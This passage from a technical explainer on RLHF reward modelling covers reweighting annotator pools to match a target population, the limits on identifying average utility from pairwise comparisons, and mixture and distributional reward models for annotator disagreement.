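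Weights computed for the whole dataset can be wrong for a single topic. If each group made half of the comparisons about aid, weights of 0.75 and 2 would reduce the high-income share on that topic to 27%, below the intended 60%. The company could compute separate weights for each topic, but it would have to decide whether the target for aid questions is all of its users or only those who ask about aid.

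Weighting usually reduces precision. A common approximation for the effective sample size, due to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

If a different person made each of the 1,000 comparisons, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,250 = 800. The standard error of a win probability of 0.6 is then about 0.017, compared with 0.015 for 1,000 people drawn directly from the target population. The formula assumes that weights are unrelated to choices. In the example, income determines every choice, so the weighted estimate has no sampling error if the shares are right. Real annotators' choices vary within each group, so an effective sample size of 800 is more realistic.

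When each annotator made many comparisons, the calculation should count annotators rather than comparisons. For the company's 20 recruits, the formula gives an effective sample of about 19 annotators, however many comparisons they made.

Eckman and colleagues tested post-stratification in a simulation on 3,000 tweets. They assumed a population split equally between people who are quick to call a tweet offensive and people who are slow to, then trained classifiers on labels from pools with too few of the first type. The skewed pools made the classifiers' predicted probabilities less accurate but hardly changed their yes-or-no accuracy. Copying the underrepresented type's labels until the proportions matched the population, which is equivalent to giving those labels more weight, made the probabilities about as accurate as those from a representative pool.

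This suggests that a developer could miss a skewed pool by checking only how often the reward model picks the preferred response. In the college-aid example, the majority prefers the same response in every pair at both 80% and 60%, so that check would not show the problem. But correcting the weights lowers the reward for "omit" from about 0.97 to 0.27 and raises the reward for the full explanation to −0.27, while the brief mention stays at 0. The trained assistant would then omit the grant 43% of the time instead of 66% at $\beta = 1$, and 69% instead of 98% at $\beta = 0.25$.

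"Omit" still ranks first, although the brief mention has the higher average utility at this income split (0.72 versus 0.6). The weights give the Borda ranking that the target population would have produced, so they do not correct the faults of the Borda rule.

### Several characteristics at once

Income is rarely the only characteristic that matters. A developer who wants to match the population on income, age and education could post-stratify on every combination of the three, but official statistics don't always give each combination's share of the population, and many combinations will have few annotators.

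Raking needs only the totals for each characteristic. The developer adjusts the weights to match the income totals, then adjusts them to match the age totals. The second step slightly disturbs the income totals, so the developer repeats both steps until neither total changes much. Suppose 50% of the company's comparisons come from high-income people under 30, 30% from high-income people over 30, and 10% from each low-income age group. The users are 60% high-income, and half are under 30. After two rounds, both totals are within a tenth of a percentage point of their targets. The final weights are 0.66 for younger high-income annotators, 0.90 for older high-income annotators, 1.70 for younger low-income annotators, and 2.31 for older low-income annotators. The developer uses them in the weighted loss as before.

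Raking preserves the annotator pool's association between income and age. If low-income users are mostly young but low-income annotators are not, the weighted pool will match the target totals for income and for age but still have the wrong proportion of people who are both young and low-income.

Inverse-propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the pool and weights people by the inverse of that probability, so someone half as likely to take part counts twice as much. The developer usually has no record of the people who didn't take part, but can combine the annotators with a reference survey of the population and train a classifier to distinguish the two groups. If $c(z)$ is the classifier's probability that a person with characteristics $z$ is an annotator, the weight is proportional to $(1 - c(z))/c(z)$. With equal numbers from each source, the college-aid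 classifier would give 0.57 for high-income people and 0.33 for low-income people, which again gives weights of 0.75 and 2. The advantage of this method is that $z$ can include continuous characteristics, such as age in years or hours per week spent using AI systems. However, the weights depend on the classifier's accuracy, and small errors in $c(z)$ affect them most where $c(z)$ is near zero.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification models the choices before it applies the population shares. Each group $g$ gets its own adjustment $u_g$ to a common reward:

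$$P_g(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) + u_g(x,a) - r(x,b) - u_g(x,b)\big)$$

A penalty on large adjustments pulls the rewards for small groups towards the common reward, and the adjustments can combine separate effects for income and age. The developer then averages the groups' predicted preferences, weighted by their shares of the target population, to get $\hat p = \sum_g q_g P_g(a \succ b)$. A single reward is trained on these averages with the loss $-\hat p \log \sigma(r_a - r_b) - (1-\hat p)\log \sigma(r_b - r_a)$.

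Suppose only three low-income annotators are over 60, and all three choose "omit". Post-stratification treats their choices as the view of every older low-income user. A multilevel model would move the estimate towards the choices of other low-income people and other older people. This makes the estimate more stable, but it understates the difference if older low-income users do have unusual preferences.

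### Experiments that changed the pool

In 2024, Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of participants matters, without training any models. They had different samples of PRISM participants choose a language model by average rating, then measured how well that model suited various groups. Samples of 100 American men chose models that suited Americans as a whole less well than those chosen by representative samples of 100 Americans. Compared with the representative samples, samples of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the population slightly better on average but suited non-white participants worse, which a developer who checked only the average would miss.

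In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They trained seven language models with DPO on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's feedback were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on white and Black participants' feedback was similar.

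Those comparisons replace one group entirely with another, so a realistic correction should have a smaller effect. If the effect is proportional to the groups' shares, moving from 80% men to 60% men would reduce toxicity by about 0.7 points. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced it by 24 points compared with no training. Training on majority votes instead of individual ratings reduced it by only 16 points, so the treatment of disagreement also seemed to matter more than gender. But majority voting also left fewer labels to train on, which could explain some of the gap.

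Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared weighting annotators with selecting a smaller panel by sortition, the random selection of citizens under demographic quotas used for citizens' assemblies. The target population was American adults, with quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They trained one model on a single panel of 145 PRISM participants and another on all 1,394 participants with usable comparisons, weighted by each person's probability of selection for such a panel. They trained a third model on all the comparisons without weights.

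The evaluation used 3,000 questions generated from a set of principles that about 1,000 broadly representative Americans had written and voted on. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers by how well they followed those principles. The weighted version of an 8-billion-parameter model beat the unweighted version in 52% of comparisons (95% confidence interval: 50.6% to 53.4%). The panel version beat the unweighted version in 62%.

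Sana and colleagues conclude that selecting a representative panel works better than correcting the data afterwards. However, they prove that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels their lottery could have drawn. The two methods therefore have the same target on average, and representation alone can't easily explain why one did so much better.

Repetition may explain why the panel model ranked first. The panel supplied only 5,737 of the full dataset's 57,750 pairs. Because every model had the same number of training updates, the panel model saw each pair about 20 times, while the others saw each pair twice. When Sana and colleagues shortened the panel model's training so that its parameters moved as far as the other models' did, it still ranked first, but it also still saw each pair about 12 times. They did not train a model on an unrepresentative panel of 145 people,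 which would have shown whether representation or repetition was responsible.

The comparison between weighted and unweighted training is cleaner because both used the same pairs. But the weighted version also counted each participant equally, while the unweighted version counted each comparison equally, so some of the two-point improvement might come from that change rather than the demographic correction.

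Both the 2025 and 2026 experiments trained assistants directly with DPO and used language models as judges, so they don't measure the effect on a separate reward model.

### Where weighting fails

Weights become extreme when a group is rare in the pool. If only 2% of the 1,000 college-aid comparisons came from low-income people, each of those 20 comparisons would need a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would drop from 1,000 to about 120. The reward model would then depend heavily on those 20 comparisons. A developer can detect this by checking the largest weights and the effective sample size, or by removing one annotator at a time and seeing whether the ranking changes.

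Capping the weights reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 5, the effective sample size rises to about 565, but the weighted pool is 86% high-income instead of 60%. Which error is worse depends on how much individuals vary and how much the groups disagree.

No finite weight can represent a group that has no annotators. Consider a pool in which every annotator is high-income, when high-income people make up only 60% of the target population. A program that computes weights only for the groups it finds may run normally and give every comparison the same weight, which leaves the loss unchanged. The developer can catch the error by checking that the target shares of the groups present add up to 1, since in this example they add up to 0.6.

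Even a large pool soon runs out of suitable people when a developer tries to match several characteristics. In the sortition experiment, the largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 of the 1,394 participants, even with a 10% relative tolerance on each target. To reach that size, Sana and colleagues also recruited outside the United States, and only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from within the country. Under these quotas, a British participant is interchangeable with an American living in Ohio of the same age, religion and education.

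A more serious problem arises when preferences affect who takes part within a group. Suppose the low-income people who signed up as annotators were the ones who cared most about financial aid, and 40% of all low-income users would prefer the assistant to omit it. The true probability that a user prefers "omit" to "full explanation" is then $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.76$. The original pool gives 0.8 and the weighted pool gives 0.6, so weighting by the correct income shares makes the error four times as large, increasing it from 0.04 to 0.16.

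The company could not detect this from the weights or the effective sample size. It would need outside evidence, such as a small random sample of users who answer the same comparisons. It could also recruit through a second channel, or compare people who volunteered immediately with people who joined only after several invitations. If people with the same recorded characteristics choose differently depending on how they joined, those characteristics don't account for the selection.

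Demographic categories may also predict preferences too poorly for weighting to have much effect. Weighting changes a win probability by

$$\sum_g (q_g - s_g)\, P_g(a \succ b)$$

With two groups, reweighting moves the win probability by the change in one group's share multiplied by the difference between the groups' win probabilities. In the college-aid example, that difference is the maximum of 100 points, so a 20-point change in the income share moves the win probability by 20 points. If the groups differed by only 10 points, the same correction would move it by 2 points, which is about one standard error with 800 effective comparisons, so the company would lose precision to make a correction it could barely detect.

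Ali and colleagues found substantial disagreement within every demographic group they used for training. They measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Some of that disagreement may come from careless rating, but some probably reflects differences in values that gender, ethnicity and political orientation don't capture. One alternative is to group people by their choices instead of their demographics.

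Weighting also cannot help when none of the responses offered to annotators expressed what a group wanted. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the usual responses of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled in the ordinary way contained one that leaned towards traditional values. When a set had none, people who would have preferred such a response had to choose on some other basis, so giving their choices more weight would not recover the missing preference.

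Asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%. In an experiment where a language model labelled the preferred responses, fine-tuning on ordinary response sets barely shifted models towards the chosen values, with win rates near 50%. With the more diverse sets, win rates rose to roughly 70–90%. Varying the responses may therefore help a developer more than adjusting the weights, at least where the existing responses are very similar.

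### Whether a large network responds to the weights

The calculations above assume that the reward model fits a compromise between conflicting choices. A large network might instead fit every choice separately, and then the weights could stop mattering.

If a pair of responses appears in the data once, its loss is $-w \log \sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the reward gap in favour of the winner. Increasing the gap lowers the loss whether $w$ is 0.75 or 2, so a network that is free to fit the pair will keep increasing the gap. The weight affects only how quickly the gap grows. If annotators disagree about the same pair, no reward gap can fit all their choices. With four high-income choices weighted 0.75 each against one low-income choice weighted 2, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(4 \times 0.75 / 2) \approx 0.41$, whatever the size of the network. This gap gives the response preferred by the high-income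 annotators a win probability of 0.6.

Byrd and Lipton found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019) that importance weights influenced deep network classifiers early in training but had less and less effect as training continued. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect.

Preference datasets may be vulnerable to the same problem, because most prompts have only one annotator. This is true of PRISM and Anthropic's public data, though Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. In the tweet simulation, where weighting worked well for offensive language, each tweet had nine or more labels, many of them conflicting. PRISM's single annotator per prompt could be one reason weighting had so little effect in the sortition experiment, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Sana and colleagues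 also found that the benefit of weighting grew from 0.038 to 0.076, on a scale of 0 to 4, as models went from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

Reward models can also exaggerate a pattern in their data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites evidence that annotators chose the longer response in 56–63% of comparisons across open datasets, and that reward models trained on such data strongly favoured longer responses. It proposes measuring how a trained reward model responds to changes in the weight of individual pairs, using the results to choose new weights, and retraining. The method is meant to remove biases such as this one, not to match a population, but the same measurement could show whether demographic weights are having their intended effect.

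A simpler check is to train the reward model with and without the weights and compare its predictions on pairs left out of training. In the college-aid example, the weights should lower the predicted probability that "omit" beats "brief mention" from 73% to 57%. If it stays near 73%, the weights have had little effect, and the company could train for fewer passes or collect choices from several annotators on each pair.

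## What comparison data can reveal about the population

Reweighting by income requires a record of each annotator's income. Suppose the college-aid company kept no such record and has only anonymous choices. In these choices, "omit" beats each of the other responses 80% of the time, and "brief mention" beats "full explanation" 80% of the time. The two income groups in the running example would produce these figures, but so would a very different population.

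| Ranking, best to worst | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Omit, brief, full | 80% | 60% |
| Brief, omit, full | 0% | 20% |
| Full, omit, brief | 0% | 20% |
| Full, brief, omit | 20% | 0% |

In population 2, "omit" beats "brief mention" among the 60% in the first row and the 20% in the third row. Both "omit" and "brief mention" beat "full explanation" among the 80% in the first two rows. All three win probabilities are 0.8, as in population 1, so the company could not tell which population it has from any amount of anonymous data.

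The difference matters if the company wants the assistant to give the response that the fewest people rank last. A fifth of population 1 ranks "omit" last, but nobody in population 2 does, so the company would choose the brief mention for population 1 and "omit" for population 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, among voting rules that award points for each place in a person's ranking, the Borda rule is essentially the only one that a developer can compute from win probabilities alone.

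A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. The shares of the population holding each ranking must add up to 1, so there are five unknown numbers, but comparisons give only three win probabilities, one for each pair of responses. With ten responses there are about 3.6 million rankings and 45 win probabilities.

The company could distinguish the two populations by asking each person two questions and keeping their answers together. In population 1, 20% of people prefer "brief mention" to "omit" and also prefer "full explanation" to "brief mention", but nobody in population 2 has both preferences. If 20 people from population 1 answered both questions, there would be about a 1% chance that none of them chose the fuller response both times. The test is less clear-cut if annotators make mistakes. If they gave the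 wrong answer 10% of the time, 17% of population 1 and 4% of population 2 would choose the fuller response both times, while the win probabilities would still be identical in the two populations, at 0.74.

For three responses, two comparisons per person are enough to find the share of people who hold each ranking, as long as different people receive different pairs of questions. Anyone who prefers full to brief and brief to omit must have the ranking full, brief, omit, and a similar pair of answers identifies each of the other rankings. Two comparisons per person are not enough for four responses, because there are 23 unknown shares and pairs of answers from the same person supply at most 21 independent figures (six win probabilities and 15 joint probabilities). A prompt to a language model has practically unlimited possible responses, so stronger results need an assumption about how a person's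 preferences for different responses are related.

These methods describe the annotator pool, which may still differ from the company's users.

### Why average utility is not identifiable

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always rank responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data on every pair. Their proof uses two responses, $a$ and $b$, and everyone values $a$ at 0. In one population, half the people value $b$ at 3 and half at −1, so its average utility is 1. In another, half value $b$ at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. Half the people in each population prefer $b$ and half prefer $a$, so the comparison data are the same. Any method must therefore give both populations the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one of them.

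The proof assumes that people always choose the response they value more. Under this assumption, recording who made each choice would not help distinguish the two populations, because half the annotators in each would choose $b$ every time.

People's choices are usually noisier than this. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any preference model in which the probability of choosing a response varies continuously with the reward gap, including Bradley–Terry, when the population has at least two types of people. Suppose 70% of people prefer $a$ by 1 and 30% prefer $b$ by 4. With Bradley–Terry noise, $a$ wins 51.7% of comparisons, even though $b$'s average utility is higher by 0.5. If everyone preferred $a$ by 0.07, it would also win 51.7%. Halpern and colleagues explain that the problem arises because the relationship between reward gap and win probability is curved. If it were a straight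 line, the average win probability would give the average gap.

When choices are noisy, knowing which person made each choice does help distinguish the two populations. Suppose each person in this example compared $a$ and $b$ twice, with independent errors. In the divided population, 37% would choose $a$ both times, compared with 27% in the uniform population. Real annotators may remember their first answer, in which case their errors would not be independent.

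Shirali and colleagues estimate how often a person would make the same choice twice without asking anyone the same question twice. They do this with a model trained on pairs of different comparisons made by the same person. From its predictions they estimate how much the reward gap varies between people, and they use this variance to correct the DPO loss. They also prove that estimators of the usual kind, which minimise an average loss over the data, cannot reliably find this variance from anonymous comparisons. In a simulation with three types of user, the corrected method favoured the responses with the highest average reward, unlike ordinary DPO. The correction is an approximation that works best when reward gaps are small. In the 70:30 example, their formula gives a variance of 1.9, but the true variance is 5.25.

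With more information about annotators, a developer can recover average reward exactly, at least in theory. Suppose there are two equally common types, and one person of each type judges every pair. If their reward gaps are $g_1$ and $g_2$ and both follow the Bradley–Terry model, then among the cases where they agree, the odds that they chose $a$ are

$$\frac{\sigma(g_1)\,\sigma(g_2)}{\sigma(-g_1)\,\sigma(-g_2)} = e^{g_1+g_2}$$

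The exponent is twice the average gap, so the developer can train on the agreements and ignore the disagreements. This wastes data, but Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, any method that trains the assistant directly on such data and reliably finds the best policy must discard the disagreements. Doing so would fail completely for the college-aid company, whose two income groups disagree about every pair. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average them.

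These impossibility results show that every method fails on some population, but many populations may be easier. Halpern and colleagues report a bound by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on the worst case. Suppose every utility lies between 0 and 1, and annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model in which a number $\eta$ multiplies the reward gap, so that a larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices. If each person makes one comparison and $\eta$ is large, then for any rule there is a population in which the best policy has roughly $\eta/2$ times the average utility of the policy the rule picks. The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more consistent, because a consistent annotator makes the same choice whether the preference is moderate or strong.

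### One comparison per person, or two

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, learn more about the population by assuming more about preferences. They describe each response by a list of $d$ numerical features, $\phi$, and each person by a list of weights, $\theta$. A person's utility for a response is the weighted sum $\theta \cdot \phi$. They assume that $\theta$ has length 1 for everyone, that people always choose the response with the higher utility, and that the developer can find two responses whose features differ in any chosen direction $q$.

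Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find average utility. The developer chooses directions at random. For any one person, the average of all the directions they would choose points the same way as $\theta$, because the sideways parts cancel out. Averaging over everyone gives the average weights $\bar\theta$:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(q)\,q\big]$$

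Here $Q(q)$ is the fraction of people who prefer the response that lies further in direction $q$, and $c_d$ is a known constant. The average utility of any response is then $\bar\theta \cdot \phi$.

This is consistent with the earlier impossibility results because it relies on comparisons that trade one feature against another. Suppose the college-aid company could add essay feedback worth 0.5 to every user. High-income users would accept a brief mention of the grant to get the feedback, since 0.8 + 0.5 is more than the 1 they get from "omit". They would not accept the full explanation, since 0 + 0.5 is less than 1. These two choices show that high-income users mind a brief mention much less than a full explanation, which comparisons among the original three responses could not show.

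A person's trade-offs reveal only how strong their preferences are relative to one another. To compare people, Ge and colleagues have to assume that every $\theta$ has length 1, which makes everyone's preferences equally strong overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues' counterexample and their original story about the Pell Grant both depend on people caring by different amounts. A developer who uses Ge and colleagues' method has chosen to give everyone's preferences the same total strength without measuring how strong they are.

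The other assumptions hold only roughly for language models. People may value a feature such as brevity for some prompts and dislike it for others. A developer can generate many responses but may not be able to produce a pair that differs in exactly the required way, for example only in accuracy. The method may also need a lot of data. With 100 features, the simplest estimator based on the formula needs about 31,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error in $\bar\theta$ to 0.1. With 4,096 features, the size of the internal representation in some 8-billion-parameter language models, it needs about 1.3 million.

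One comparison per person can't show how much a response's utility varies between people. Ge and colleagues consider a population in which half the people have weights very close to $\theta$ and half have almost exactly the opposite weights. Whatever $\theta$ is, every comparison splits evenly and every response has an average utility of zero. The data therefore can't distinguish responses that leave everyone indifferent from those that please half the population and upset the other half. A developer might want to penalise unequal results, for example by scoring each response as its average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation. That score is not identifiable from one comparison per person.

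This negative result is more secure than the positive one, because if single comparisons can't reveal inequality when the developer can ask about any direction, they can't reveal it when the developer has less choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for annotators who choose with Bradley–Terry noise.

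Two comparisons per person remove the obstacle. Replacing one pair of people with opposite weights by another such pair leaves every win probability unchanged, but it changes how often a person's two answers go the same way, which the developer can now observe. Ge and colleagues prove that these joint frequencies identify the whole distribution of weights, and therefore any measure of inequality. The proof also covers noisy choices, including Bradley–Terry. It still needs all the assumptions about features and directions, so for real data it is best read as a limit on what two comparisons could achieve.

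### Choosing from three responses

Asking people to pick the best of three responses also distinguishes the two college-aid populations, even if the answers are anonymous. Nobody in population 1 would pick the brief mention, but 20% of population 2 would.

These answers and the win probabilities together give the share of people with each ranking. In both populations, 20% of people prefer the brief mention to "omit". Anyone in that 20% who doesn't rank the brief mention first must rank the full explanation first, so their ranking is full, brief, omit. The share with that ranking is 20% minus the share who rank the brief mention first, which is $0.2 - 0 = 0.2$ in population 1 and $0.2 - 0.2 = 0$ in population 2. The same subtraction works for the other five rankings.

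*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which a person's utilities for different responses can be correlated. For instance, people who especially like the brief mention may also tend to like the full explanation. The paper shows that best-of-three choices identify these correlations, which pairwise comparisons do not, and it provides an estimator with guarantees for limited data. Halpern and colleagues add that the result depends on structural conditions. A developer could test whether the model suits real annotators by checking its predictions on best-of-three choices left out of training.

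### What to collect from each annotator

The easiest improvement is to store a pseudonymous identifier, such as a random code, with each comparison. A company that pays its annotators already knows who did which work, so the main drawback is the risk to privacy. A long series of choices about money, health or religion could expose someone's views or even identify them, especially if they wrote their own prompts. Since even two linked comparisons are useful, a developer could give each annotator a new code after every few comparisons and delete the record that connects the codes. This would protect annotators better, but it would prevent the developer from studying individuals in depth or limiting the influence of the most active ones.

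The linked comparisons are most informative when they overlap, as "omit" against "brief mention" and "brief mention" against "full explanation" do. However, a fixed budget covers fewer people if each makes more than one comparison. If 500 people from population 1 made two comparisons each, the standard error of a win probability of 0.8 would be 0.018, compared with 0.013 for 1,000 people who made one each. Repeating a few questions, spaced well apart, would also help the company separate lasting disagreement from inconsistency.

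A ranking of three responses supplies three linked comparisons, and the annotator reads three responses instead of the six that separate comparisons would require. Rankings therefore probably cost less per comparison, though each task takes longer. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers often convert rankings into separate pairs before training. If they don't record which pairs came from the same ranking, they lose the link between them. Rankings also hide some of the noise in annotators' judgements. Annotators must put the responses in a consistent order even if they hardly care about some of them, so a ranking can't show the contradictions that separate comparisons would expose.

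Forcing people to choose can make them appear to disagree when they don't. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from answers that don't fit a two-way choice. If 60% of users ranked omit first, brief second and full third, and the other 40% had no preference and picked at random, every win probability would again be 0.8. An "about the same" button would reveal this with only one more option on the screen, although some annotators might overuse it to save effort.

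Asking people whether a preference is slight or strong helps show how intense it is. Suppose college-aid users call a preference strong if the difference in value is at least 0.5. When they compare "omit" with "brief mention", the 80% who choose "omit" would say "slight" and the 20% who choose the brief mention would say "strong". Ge and colleagues prove that one such answer per person can identify the whole distribution of weights in their model if everyone uses the same threshold and the developer can control how far apart the two responses are. People are unlikely to share a threshold, and a group that habitually says "strong" would gain influence. Repeated answers from the same person would let the developer adjust for these differences.

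Response times may also indicate how strong a preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary for one of the two options, which happens sooner when the preference is stronger. In the basic version of the model, doubling a reward gap from 3 to 6 reduces the average decision time from 60% to 33% of what it is when the person is indifferent. Response times can therefore help distinguish between strengths of preference that lead to nearly the same choices.

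Echenique and colleagues show that choices and response times together identify the population's average preference, even when the comparisons are anonymous. They assume that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding (the same "boundary"), but the developer doesn't have to know that amount in advance. They say that standard datasets for language models don't yet record response times and that recording them would take very little extra equipment or software.

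Response times are likely to be noisy. An annotator may spend minutes reading two long responses and seconds deciding between them, so the recorded time would depend mostly on length, reading speed and interruptions. Some people are also more cautious than others, which violates the assumption of a shared boundary. If low-income annotators read more slowly because they work on phones, the method could underestimate how strong their preferences are. Timing is also a form of workplace monitoring, and annotators who know about it may rush. A developer could start with short responses and hide the choice buttons until the annotator has finished reading, so that the recorded time is mostly decision time.

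## Modelling disagreement when annotators' groups are not recorded

The main methods for modelling disagreement need different records. Suppose the college-aid company gives each annotator a code but never asks about income. It can then tell which comparisons came from the same person and look for groups of people who choose alike. Without the codes, it could still model how much people disagree about each response, but not who disagrees with whom.

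| Method | Data it needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of reward models | Several comparisons per annotator, linked by a code | A reward for each group, the group's share of the annotators, and each annotator's probability of belonging to it |
| Distributional preference learning | Anonymous comparisons | An average value for each response, and how much that value varies |
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Several annotators per comparison, no codes | A weighted set of rewards that reproduces the win probabilities |
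| Low-rank reward model | Several comparisons per annotator, linked by a code | A few shared reward components, and each annotator's weights on them |

### A mixture of reward models

A mixture model assumes that every annotator belongs to one of $K$ groups. Group $k$ makes up a share $\eta_k$ of the annotators and has its own reward $r_k$, and its members choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm for fitting mixtures, alternates between two steps. Write $\Delta_{kij}$ for the reward gap, under $r_k$, between the winner and the loser of annotator $i$'s comparison $j$. The first step estimates the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to group $k$:

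$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j \sigma(\Delta_{kij})}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_j \sigma(\Delta_{lij})}$$

The second step updates the shares and the rewards, where $n$ is the number of annotators:

$$\eta_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}, \qquad r_k \leftarrow \text{the reward that minimises } \sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j -\log \sigma(\Delta_{kij})$$

The reward update is ordinary reward-model training with each comparison weighted by its annotator's membership probability. The developer repeats both steps until the shares stop changing. In code, adding logarithms is safer than multiplying many small probabilities.

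Suppose each college-aid annotator makes three comparisons, each between a response that omits the grant and one that explains it in full. The company starts by assuming that there are two groups of equal size, and guesses that the first chooses the full explanation 30% of the time and the second 60%. Under these guesses, an annotator who chose the full explanation all three times belongs to the second group with probability $0.6^3/(0.6^3+0.3^3) = 0.89$. The estimated share of the second group is 30% after one round of estimation, 23% after two and 20%, the correct figure, after three.

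If each annotator had made only one comparison, the same starting guesses would produce a share of 42% after the first round, and further rounds would not change it. The estimates would then be that one group chooses the full explanation 31% of the time and the other 12%, which already reproduces the overall 20%. Different starting guesses would lead to different estimates that fit equally well.

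EM's result also depends on its starting point, even with better data. If all the groups start with identical rewards and equal shares, every annotator has the same membership probabilities and the groups never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues start from K-means, a simple clustering algorithm, and warn that EM can settle on a poor solution. The usual precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the solution that best predicts choices left out of training.

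The shares are fractions of annotators, not of comparisons, so for the company's 20 recruits EM would put the high-income share at 50%, although high-income people made 80% of the comparisons. The formula for $\gamma_{ik}$ also assumes that groups do not differ in which prompts they see. If low-income annotators ask most of the questions about aid, the prompts are evidence of group membership that the formula does not use. The resulting error is largest for annotators who made few comparisons.

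Adding groups never worsens the fit to the training data, so the developer should choose $K$ by how well the model predicts the choices of annotators left out of training. The developer uses half of each such annotator's choices to estimate the probability that they belong to each group, then predicts the other half by averaging the groups' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. For the choice between omitting the grant and explaining it, a single reward has a loss of 0.50 per comparison. Two groups reduce the loss almost to zero, so a third can barely improve it. The best $K$ is rarely this clear with real data. Chidambaram and colleagues tuned $K$ on validation data from each of their simulated groups and chose four in both experiments, although one experiment had only three types of annotator. Accuracy showed no trend with $K$.

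Chidambaram and colleagues designed their version for DPO, so it has no separate reward model. They replace $r_k(x,a)$ with $\beta \log \frac{\pi_k(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid x)}$, where $\pi_k$ is an assistant trained for group $k$, and keep both updates. (Their pseudocode omits the factor $\beta$ that appears in their derivation.) They ran five rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model and $\beta = 0.1$. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of groups, because each group has its own assistant. They then combine these assistants into one by limiting the worst group's regret.

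In their larger experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 annotators from four countries. Each annotator answered 32 opinion-poll questions, with probabilities set by their country's actual response rates. For each country, the researchers reported which assistant in the set suited it best.

| Country (share of annotators) | Ordinary DPO | EM version | DPO with the country known |
|---|---|---|---|
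| Britain (15%) | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia (20%) | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico (30%) | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan (35%) | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

The smallest group gained most, but the average gain over ordinary DPO is less than half a point. Even that small gain comes from a comparison that gives the EM version an advantage, because it could offer each country the best match from several assistants. The EM version also had wider margins in favour of the chosen answers, but wider margins without higher accuracy mostly indicate more confident predictions.

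In the second experiment, two of the three simulated personality types had exactly opposite preferences, and each annotator made a single choice. When annotators chose between two options, accuracy for the opposed types was 51.5% and 55.0%, close to guessing. When they chose the best of three, it rose to 58.4% for both. Assistants trained with the types known reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so a third option helped, but most of the gap remained.

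### Distributional preference learning

In the 2023 work that introduced the Pell Grant example, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a method that works with anonymous comparisons. Instead of one score, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu(a)$ and a variance $v(a)$ for each response. These describe how much the response is worth to a randomly drawn person, on the assumption that values follow a normal distribution and that each response's value is an independent draw. The loss for a comparison in which $a$ beat $b$ is

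$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{v(a)+v(b)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Implementing this takes one extra output, which the developer exponentiates to keep the variance positive. If two means differ by 1, the predicted win probability is 84% when each variance is 0.5 and 69% when each is 2. A second version divides the range of values into fixed steps and outputs a probability for each step, so it does not need the normal distribution.

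To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt the r-squared statistic from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[v(a)]}$$

$r^2$ is the fraction of the variation in value that depends on the response itself, and the rest comes from hidden context. More data of the same kind will not bring $r^2$ to 1, because the variance reflects disagreement rather than a shortage of data.

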